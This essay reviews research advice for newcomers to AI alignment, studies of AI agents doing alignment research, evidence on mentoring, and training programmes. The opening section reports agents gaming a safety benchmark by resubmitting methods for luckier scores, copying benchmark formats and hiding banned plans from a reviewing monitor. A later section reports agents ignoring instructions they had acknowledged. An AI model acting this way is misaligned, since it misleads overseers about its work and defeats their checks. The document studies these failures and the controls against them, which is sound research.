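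An agent may also raise its score without doing the task better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents tried to improve small models' scores on safety benchmarks. A monitoring model read the agents' records and reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a banned plan from the model that reviewed its proposals. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating.

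Resubmitting inflates results because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 150 equally good methods each got a score with a standard error of two points, the winner would look about five points better than it is. Chen and colleagues never showed the agents any test examples and kept one whole benchmark secret. They also made each agent describe its method before seeing a result, and had a second model compare the description with the code. A researcher working alone can do a simpler version of this by keeping 300 test conversations where the agent can't reach them and using them only once.

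These checks can't catch everything. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent might have got more past the monitor.

The third problem is flattery, since models tend to hold back criticism of the person they are talking to. Nanda gets around this by pretending that somebody else wrote the work and he finds it annoying, so that agreeing with him means criticising it. The feedback he once received on a blog post included a section called "Slight Smugness".

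The model may then invent flaws, which Nanda calls "the right problem to have". That is true for someone who can tell real flaws from invented ones. Nanda says the trick probably won't work for beginners attacking their own research arguments, but might help. One way to check is to use the same prompt on work known to be sound. If the criticism is just as long and damning, the criticism of the first piece is weak evidence that it is flawed.

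### Agents with a score to improve

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether agents can do a whole piece of alignment research by themselves. They chose ten well-known failures and a small open model for each. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks.

For each failure, four agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. Then five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method in a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and saw its score. The agents shared their results and code on a forum.

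The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes. If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this number over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

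For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held up in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with people. They paid 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for the same benchmarks, and collected 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

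This comparison favours the agents. The people submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 they had tried and scored. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat it as a direct comparison. Two of them also work at Anthropic, whose models they were testing. The costs are still striking. At the $4 an hour they give for an agent, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting graphics processors, while they paid $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

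In a second, more informative comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. An agent's starting idea apparently matters little when the agent can test one in half an hour.

In another test, closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, by writing training data. The resulting model reached 65% on an alignment score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the agent was trying to raise this score, which covers only the ten chosen failures.

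### Agents with an open question

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a task with no score to improve. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about how well people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 for model use to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

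| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Train a small model to stop one known kind of misbehaviour | Answer the main question of an unpublished paper |
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Six days |
| Feedback during the work | A score for every method | Reviews of drafts by other AI systems |
| Final judge | Benchmarks, one of them secret | The authors of the original paper |
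| Result | Improvement on all ten failures | Scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 |

The authors rejected both papers. The agents had no trouble with the engineering: they ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken GPU set-ups, and got reviews by email. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their collaborators whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Nine of the eleven who answered expected them to.

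The agents failed at things that the guides try to teach. They started with hypotheses similar to the authors' own but dropped them after small tests on made-up or hand-picked data. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued in its paper that no method of that kind could work. One author called this "a huge leap", and the argument falls well short of Steinhardt's standard for ruling out an approach.

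The agents also responded poorly to good criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made, but listed them among minor points. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again, although both spent less than half of their money. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it recognises bad papers or rejects everything.

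Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers had already answered the question their own way, and knew that an AI had written the paper. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which may have affected how they read the logs. The team tried to guard against this by releasing the reviews and repeating one of the two tasks with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software. That agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, but otherwise failed in much the same ways. Newer models are already available, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

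Together, the two studies indicate that agents can improve a number when they get it back every half hour, but do much worse when they have to decide what would count as an answer. Alignment research involves many such decisions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this is dangerous even if no agent attempts sabotage, because people and agents could miss the same mistakes, and developers could become confident that their next system is safe when it isn't. The risk is especially high in conceptual research, where an agent could write a hundred failure stories in an afternoon, but somebody still has to judge which are plausible.

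### Which skills are worth more now?

Perez's 70% weight on "getting ideas to work quickly" is probably the most outdated part of the older advice. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, whom Willison (2026) quotes, used to test a new idea by building a rough version or asking a student to run a short experiment. Now he can do it with Claude Code and "a few days of GPU time". Typing fast and remembering how a library works matter much less to someone in his position, though Nanda's September 2025 guide still lists knowing the right keyboard shortcuts as a useful habit.

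Advice to keep experiments running is also somewhat less useful now that anyone can start five at once. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* warns that switching between them all day is exhausting, and says there is no need to keep agents busy when the researcher is confused or not excited about any particular experiment.

Chen and colleagues found that choosing a method mattered little when AI agents could measure success, but choosing what to measure mattered a lot. This is narrower than the common claim that choosing what to work on has become the valuable skill. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their gains didn't generalise. They also need an existing benchmark, so they can't work on a danger that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

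People may also be useful for trying ideas that agents don't. Agents tended to follow the dominant literature, and 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model rated as sufficiently novel. The scores were as good or better, but in open-ended tests the novel method did much better for one failure and worse for the other. Still, a researcher who can test an unfashionable idea is less likely to duplicate what an agent would have done.

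Judging results has become more valuable. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, both the agent's reviewer and the human reviewer pointed out that six failed attempts don't rule out a whole family of methods. The human reviewer treated this as a central flaw, while the agent gave it about as much weight as the minor complaints.

### Do beginners who delegate still learn?

Many students learned to run experiments by doing short, simple ones like those Papailiopoulos once gave to students. Nanda also advises beginners to practise coding and debugging first. Beginners who leave both to an agent may never find out whether an idea failed because it was bad or because the agent tested it badly.

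Nanda's rule depends on what the beginner wants from the code:

- If the aim is to learn, as in a coding tutorial, they should write the code themselves and use a model only as a tutor. They can also ask a model to write exercises, with empty functions to fill in and tests to pass.
- If they will never use the code again, an agent can write all of it.
- If they care about the code, they should use an editor with a built-in model, such as Cursor, which makes the model's changes easy to read. In September 2025, Nanda called Claude Code tempting but bad for learning.

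He also suggests that beginners who are writing up a project rewrite the key experiments by hand if a model wrote most of the code, in case it introduced mistakes.

AI agents could also help beginners learn to choose projects, which people otherwise learn very slowly. If an agent cuts a small project from five days to one, a beginner can finish 20 projects in four weeks instead of 4, and so gets five times as much practice. But this practice is worth much less if they can't tell whether the results are right.

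Nanda noticed that his trainees in early 2025 were much better than those six months before, and he attributes a good part of this to better models. This is evidence that people do better research with good models, but not that they learn more. Measuring how much they learned would require comparing the two groups on a task without the models, or on the parts of research that models do badly.

Until somebody does this, beginners can take the simple precaution of doing their first few projects mostly by hand. After that, they can write down what they expect before opening an agent's report, and explain each surprise before starting the next experiment. Someone who regularly can't explain the surprises has probably delegated too much.

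### Advice that models write, and advice they read

Models now help produce the guides too. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped Nanda draft his account of his research process. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he says he usually talks for as long as he needs to, then uses a saved prompt that has the model write a draft, criticise it and write another. He reads only the second draft. He prepared for the interview with several hours of dictation. But he tells beginners not to let a model write their papers, because readers can often tell.

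For the account of his research process, Nanda gave the model his old posts as well as a voice memo. The posts fill gaps in the memo, but where he has changed his mind without saying so, the model could fill a gap with something he no longer believes. He has to catch that when he reads the draft.

Some advice is now written for models. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* describes entries in the file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads. One defines the abbreviation "SOP" (standard operating procedure), which tells the agent to work on a separate copy of the code, list the tasks before starting, run the experiments with a particular tool, and show the results in a form that is easy to browse. An agent also periodically reads the records of past sessions to find things that took too much effort, and the researcher uses what it finds to improve the tools and instructions.

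A reader of Nanda's post on his research process condensed posts like it into instructions for the models he uses. He expects to do the same for his organisation's automated safety researcher, but hasn't yet tested whether such instructions help.

Kirgis and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for doubt. In trial runs, the agents committed to an approach too early, so for the main runs the researchers told them to spend a minimum amount of time exploring. The agents acknowledged the rule but later ignored it, along with limits on the length of the paper. Nanda similarly found that people didn't become more sceptical when he told them to.

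Written material seemed to help Chen and colleagues' agents when it told them what others had tried. Without the survey of earlier research, the share of the gap they closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, and without the shared forum it fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could partly be luck.

Agents followed rules more reliably when something enforced them. Chen and colleagues' evaluation program refused to score any method that the monitor hadn't approved. If an agent should test at least 300 conversations before it gives up on an idea, making the program reject smaller tests would probably work better than adding another line to the instructions.

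## How do readers use this advice, and does it make them better researchers?

Reading lists, comments and study notes show that newcomers find the guides and try to use them, but not whether they do better research as a result. People who read research advice leave only these kinds of scattered records, whereas researchers can check an agent's logs to see whether it followed its instructions.

### What readers leave behind

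MAIA has the clearest reading list. It puts the research texts in the eighth and last week of its course, along with research agendas and careers. They are recommended readings, not core ones, so a fellow may finish the course without opening them. The text by Perez is *Bottom-Up Alignment Research*, not his list of tips.

Other programmes teach the same skills without showing where they got them. ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches machine-learning skills for AI safety. Its interpretability week covers linear probes and sparse autoencoders, two of the four techniques in Nanda's guide for beginners. The course may have taken them from Nanda, or may include them because interpretability researchers use them.

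One mentee, who had already worked with Perez for some months, turned his tips into flashcards. He commented that the post was full of useful advice, but also that Perez's collaborators routinely book too few meetings with Perez, which the post warns against. Those collaborators could hear the advice from Perez in person, so a stranger who reads the post once probably won't follow it any better.

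One reader who keeps public notes on Nanda's guide put a reminder at the top not to just read things. They already knew the mathematics, so they started with a textbook chapter on transformers and built a simple transformer from Nanda's template. The notes then list the guide's four techniques as things to code. They follow the guide closely, but only through its first month, and Nanda's advice on choosing projects and doubting results matters mostly after that.

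Traces like these are subject to survivorship bias, because few people who open a guide publish notes on it. Those who do may be unusually determined and might have done well with a different guide or none. People who gave up after a week leave no notes to show which advice was too hard to follow.

### Do the best performers give the best advice?

The guides cite no study that tests whether reading one helps by giving it to some newcomers and not others, then comparing their work. The most concrete evidence in them is Steinhardt's account of his own output. The case for reading them therefore depends on indirect evidence from experiments on other kinds of advice, studies of mentoring and the records of training programmes.

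*Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) tested whether people who are good at something give good advice about it, in a series of studies with 8,693 participants. In the main study, 100 people played six rounds of a word game, making as many words as they could from a board of letters in 60 seconds, and then wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 people played one round, and the researchers randomly chose some of them to read advice from one of the 100 before playing five more.

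Players did better after reading advice, but on average, advice from the best performers helped no more than advice from the others. A study with darts had similar results. The players still thought the top performers' advice had helped them more, although they knew nothing about who had written it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice*, two assistants rated the advice on seven properties, such as how clearly it was written and how easy it was to act on. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people thought the advice was, and it was unrelated to how much the advice actually helped.

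Levari and colleagues suggest three reasons why top performers' advice wasn't better. Skilled people may leave out basics they no longer think about, explain things poorly, or offer more suggestions than anyone can use. All three could apply to research guides. Perez's post contains dozens of tips, and a reader impressed by the number could, like the players, be mistaking quantity for quality. It would be sensible to try two or three for a few weeks before adding more.

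However, the word game differs from research in important ways. Someone who has supervised 20 papers has seen the same mistakes many times, so they have knowledge to pass on that the best of 100 strangers at a one-minute game lacks. Teaching experience may matter more than performance, and the study didn't test it. Players also had only a few minutes to use the advice, and the British Psychological Society notes that people given more time might have benefited from longer advice. The study is too small to rule out a modest link between skill and quality of advice. With 100 advisers, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.28. The actual chance was lower because at most about 21 players tried each person's advice.

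The study shows that fame and apparent helpfulness are poor reasons to trust a guide, though not that a famous researcher's guide is worse than anyone else's. Readers' praise is also weak evidence, because it reflects how helpful they felt the guide was, and players in these experiments misjudged how helpful the advice was.

Giving advice may help the person who gives it. In one of the experiments in *Dear Abby*, middle-school students who wrote motivational advice for younger students spent more time on homework over the next month than those who received advice from expert teachers. Adults who were struggling to save money, lose weight or find work were also more motivated by giving advice than by receiving it. These results are about motivation, and nobody measured whether the students learned more. Still, a newcomer who has stalled could try spending an hour writing a page of advice for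 someone a month behind them.

### What studies of mentors add

The guides partly stand in for mentors, so it helps to know how much mentors matter and whether a course can make people better at mentoring.

*Training Mentors of Clinical and Translational Research Scholars* (Pfund, House and colleagues, 2014) describes a randomised trial at 16 academic health centres. The trial recruited 283 faculty mentors, each paired with a junior medical researcher. It assigned 144 of the mentors to eight hours of training, in which small groups discussed case studies on topics such as agreeing on expectations and helping a junior researcher become independent. The other 139 got no training.

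The main outcome was the mentors' rating of their own skills on a seven-point scale, before the training and three months after it.

| Measure | Trained mentors | Untrained mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mentors' rating of themselves | +0.40 | +0.18 |
| Mentors who said they had changed at least one habit | 87% | 42% |
| Junior researchers who noticed at least one improvement | 68% | 57% |
| Junior researchers who noticed two or more | 44% | 24% |

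The difference in mentors' self-ratings was statistically significant but small, about a fifth of a point. The junior researchers' ratings are more convincing because nearly all of them didn't know whether their mentor had taken the training. They rated their mentors before and after the trial, and the change was no different in the two groups (p = 0.20). A difference appeared only when they re-rated, after the trial, how good their mentor had been at the start. Their memories from three months or more earlier may be inaccurate, so the trial supports a small benefit at best.

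Two results of this trial matter for judging evidence about reading. The untrained mentors' ratings also rose, nearly half as much as the trained mentors' ratings. Without this comparison group, the whole increase among trained mentors would have looked like an effect of the course. The trained mentors also lowered their opinion of their earlier skill, so the course changed what they meant by "skilled". Scores out of seven from before and after someone learns what a skill involves therefore aren't directly comparable.

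The trial didn't follow the junior researchers' careers, and the mentors were volunteers from a much larger group of 1,261 whom the investigators had contacted. Other trials don't clarify much. In *A randomized controlled trial of mentoring interventions for underrepresented minorities* (2016), mentor training may have improved how well junior researchers felt their mentors met their psychological needs, but the effect didn't last. Peer mentoring had no lasting effect either. *A randomized controlled pilot study of the University of Minnesota mentoring excellence* (2019) tested online modules, which are closer to a written guide. It concluded that the modules were worthwhile alone or combined with meetings, and mentors particularly liked the combination.

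Studies of careers find larger differences, but they can't be randomised. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) used records of 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017 to try to separate the effect of a good mentor from the tendency of good students to find good mentors. It grouped mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. In each group, one mentor later won a scientific prize. The study looked at students who had graduated before the prize and so could not have chosen the mentor because of it.

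Students of future prizewinners were about five times as likely to win prizes as the other students. After adjusting for differences such as the students' own citations, the researchers estimated that the future prizewinners' students were 2.1 times as likely to win a prize and 1.4 times as likely to join the US National Academy of Sciences.

Ma and colleagues suggest that these mentors passed on tacit knowledge, such as how to select a problem or frame a question, but they didn't measure it, and there are other explanations. They matched only on what appears in the records, so a student might have chosen a mentor for qualities that citations don't capture. A mentor who later wins a prize can also recommend former students for one. According to a Kellogg Insight article about the study, mentors convey tacit knowledge best face to face, and Uzzi worried that remote work would hurt junior researchers.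 That would fit what Collins found about lasers, but the prize data don't test it.

For about ten years after graduation, the students of future prizewinners had weaker records than the other students, averaging 28 citations a year against 37. After that, their records were stronger. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that their estimates are conservative, but it could also mean that the groups differed from the start in some way the matching missed. In either case, someone evaluating the mentors after two years would have concluded that the better ones were worse.

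The study is also relevant to the disagreement about whether beginners should follow a mentor's direction. Students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with that mentor. These are averages over whole careers, so they are consistent with starting on a mentor's project and leaving it later, but less consistent with staying on it.

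*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard et al., 2018) examined 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to later success than graduate mentors. If that is right, people keep learning from mentors well after their formal training. But postdoctoral mentors choose people who already have a track record, so selection may explain some of the difference.

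None of these studies tested written advice, but they suggest that a good mentor might double someone's chance of exceptional success. Eight hours of structured teaching moved self-ratings by a fifth of a point. A guide read alone in an evening probably does less than that teaching did, unless the reader acts on it for months.

### What ARENA and MATS report

Programmes for newcomers to alignment publish more about their results than guide writers do. ARENA's latest course, which ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026, had 571 applicants, and 26 people finished. They rated their own skills out of ten at the start and end, and estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material on their own.

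| Topic, one week each | Rating before | Rating after | Estimated time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
| Evaluations of language models | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |

There was no control group, and Pfund and colleagues found that self-ratings can rise without any training. But the participants' gains are much larger, and they surely gained skills from spending a week building reinforcement learning agents. It is less clear how much they gained compared with spending the same time on the material at home.

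The closest thing to an answer is participants' own estimates of how long they would have needed to learn the four topics alone. These add up to 9.6 weeks, and the course took four, so participants thought they had learned more than twice as fast. The estimated advantage was smallest for evaluations, the topic closest to the experiments Perez describes. Several participants said that this week gave them less immediate feedback, and some wanted clearer guidance on subjects that guides try to explain, such as what makes an evaluation good and how to think about baselines and statistical significance.

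The estimate for interpretability has also fallen, from 3.5 weeks two courses earlier to 3.2 and now 2.4. Better AI assistants may have made it easier to learn alone, but this group also included more doctoral students, who may have expected to learn faster.

One participant said ARENA hadn't taught them the material much faster than they could have learned it on their own, but had provided "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another doubted they would have learned even 10% of it alone. If the first participant is typical, the main problem for people who read guides at home is finishing the material, and better explanations won't solve that.

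The course's effect on careers is harder to see. At the end, six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety due to start within four months, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came directly from attending ARENA. Participants' enjoyment fell from 9.7 out of ten in ARENA's previous course to 8.8, but the drop is weak evidence about how much they learned.

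MATS gives larger figures. In an announcement for its summer 2026 programme, it reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded startups in the field. It also reported that in 2024, 75% of the people in a four-month extension of the programme had published their results in some form, counting forum posts and code as well as papers.

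These figures don't show how much of this MATS caused. In an analysis of its alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, MATS says that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to be among the 123 who chose to reply. It recommends treating the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

Some of its numbers are also unreliable. It reports that 94% of the most recent group worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, which can't both be true unless the categories overlap almost completely. The text gives the share of respondents at safety organisations as 50–80% or more, but no group in the table is below 83%.

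The survey is more useful on what alumni thought MATS had done for them. They mentioned research or technical skill most often (32 times), a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times, and a reference from a mentor 21 times. The last three add up to 75 mentions, so MATS has some reason to conclude that connections and credentials mattered more than skill. In an earlier analysis, only 8% of alumni told MATS that the programme had made the quality of their publication "much higher".

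MATS and ARENA are at least open about these limits. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* says in its full title that nobody has run the study, and it compares what several programmes claim. It found that the best-funded programmes shared the fewest details. BlueDot Impact, for example, says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates it counted. The programmes that publish proper reports tended to claim less.

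### Why nobody can credit the reading

Even accurate figures wouldn't show that the written advice works, because the programmes choose their participants carefully. About 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in the summer 2026 MATS programme. In its empirical track, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, so MATS selected for much the same quality it hopes to see at the end.

Suppose that 80% of MATS fellows work in AI safety two years after the programme, but that 65% would have done so without it. The programme's effect is 15 percentage points, and the rest is selection. To estimate the 65%, MATS could track the applicants who only just missed a place. Mentors already rank their applicants and put some on a waiting list, so comparing the last few people accepted with the first few on the list would take little extra work. The two groups should be nearly the same in ability,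 but the waiting lists are short, so the comparison would need several years of data.

But that comparison would measure the effect of the whole programme. MATS fellows get a mentor, a dedicated research manager, colleagues, housing, meals, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 to spend on computing, and any of these could explain why they do well. When ARENA asked its participants for the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 of the 39 gains they named were skills and knowledge, and 12 were personal connections.

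Reading is the hardest part of a program like MATS to study separately, because the guides are free. An applicant whom MATS rejects can read Nanda's and Perez's guides that evening. If accepted and rejected applicants have read the same texts, comparing them measures the effect of everything except the reading. A study of written advice therefore has to control who reads it.

### A test that somebody could run

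Such a study wouldn't be very difficult. The following design would take a few months:

1. **Recruit applicants.** The organisers invite people who applied to a training programme and can already write code, but didn't get a place. They ask them which guides they have read.
2. **Assign the texts at random.** Half of them get a guide, such as Nanda's posts on his research process. The other half get a text of the same length about language models that has no advice on how to work. Everyone gets four hours to read and take notes.
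3. **Set one task.** Everybody gets the same question, model and data, and 12 hours to write up an answer. Nanda's MATS applicants choose their own problems, which would make the results hard to compare.
4. **Hide a trap.** The organisers put a flaw in the data, such as question marks that appear only in the harmless prompts, as happened to Nanda's team by accident. They also make sure that a simple method beats the obvious complicated one.
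5. **Grade without knowing the group.** Two experienced researchers score every write-up against a list that the organisers published beforehand. It asks whether the person found the flaw, tried the simple method, used random examples, and claimed no more than the evidence supported.

The number of people needed depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. Statisticians measure the effect in standard deviations of the scores, and usually call 0.5 moderate. The table is based on an 80% chance of detecting the effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

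| Effect of the guide | Share of the other group that the average guide reader beats | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (small) | 58% | 394 |
| 0.5 (moderate) | 69% | 64 |
| 0.8 (large) | 79% | 26 |

A study would need 128 people to detect a moderate effect, about five times the 26 in an ARENA course. If someone split those 26 into two groups, they could reliably detect only an effect of more than one standard deviation, which is larger than any text is likely to produce.

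Real grading is noisy, so the study would need more people. If 40% of the variation in one grader's scores is noise, a true effect of 0.5 looks like 0.39, and the study needs about 105 people in each group. Averaging two graders' scores lowers this to about 84. A fifth of the participants may drop out, so the organisers would need to invite about 210 people in total, only a tenth of the number MATS turned away in 2026. If each grader spent 20 minutes on each write-up, the two would need about 112 hours in total.

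The trap alone would be a weaker measure, because each person either finds it or doesn't. If 30% of the control group and 50% of the guide readers found the flaw, the organisers would need about 93 people in each group to detect the difference. The trap is still worth including, because it would show whether the specific habits Nanda recommends make readers more sceptical.

The organisers should compare the groups as assigned, including people who never opened the guide, because counting only those who read it carefully would select diligent people again. They shouldn't ask participants whether the guide helped, since the word-game players couldn't tell. They also shouldn't run the test as part of a real application, because it would be unfair to give half the candidates better preparation. The control group could get the guide when the study ends.

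Some potential participants will have already read the guides, so the organisers would do better to recruit people who are new to the field, such as undergraduates who know some machine learning. They could instead include people who have read the guides and make sure each group has the same proportion of them. But if half of the participants had already learned what the guide teaches, the measured effect would be half as large, and the study would need four times as many people to detect it.

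Finding out which guide is best would take far more people. Two sensible guides probably differ less from each other than either does from no guide, and detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two guides takes nearly 800 people. Comparing many advisers can take thousands. *Advice Giving Experiment*, a registered trial of recorded advice, planned for 157 advisers with 64 listeners each, a total of 10,048 people, which is more beginners than alignment research could supply for a trial.

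AI agents would be cheaper subjects. Chen and colleagues give a cost of $4 an hour for an agent, so 128 runs of 12 hours would cost about $6,100, plus graphics processors. Half of the agents would get the guide in their instructions. This would test whether the guide contains information that improves the work, which would be useful to people who already paste such posts into their agents' instructions. It wouldn't show whether a person learns from the guide, because people forget, get bored and have habits to change.

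A 12-hour task can also test only some kinds of advice. It can show whether readers start experiments sooner, check baselines and doubt a pleasing result, but not whether they choose better projects, since the organisers chose this one and the future prizewinners' students took about ten years to pull ahead. For conceptual research, the graders would have to agree on what a good answer looks like. The organisers could avoid the need for that agreement by setting a proposal that experienced researchers have already broken and counting how many of the known failure stories each person finds, but they would still need a grader who could recognise a new one.
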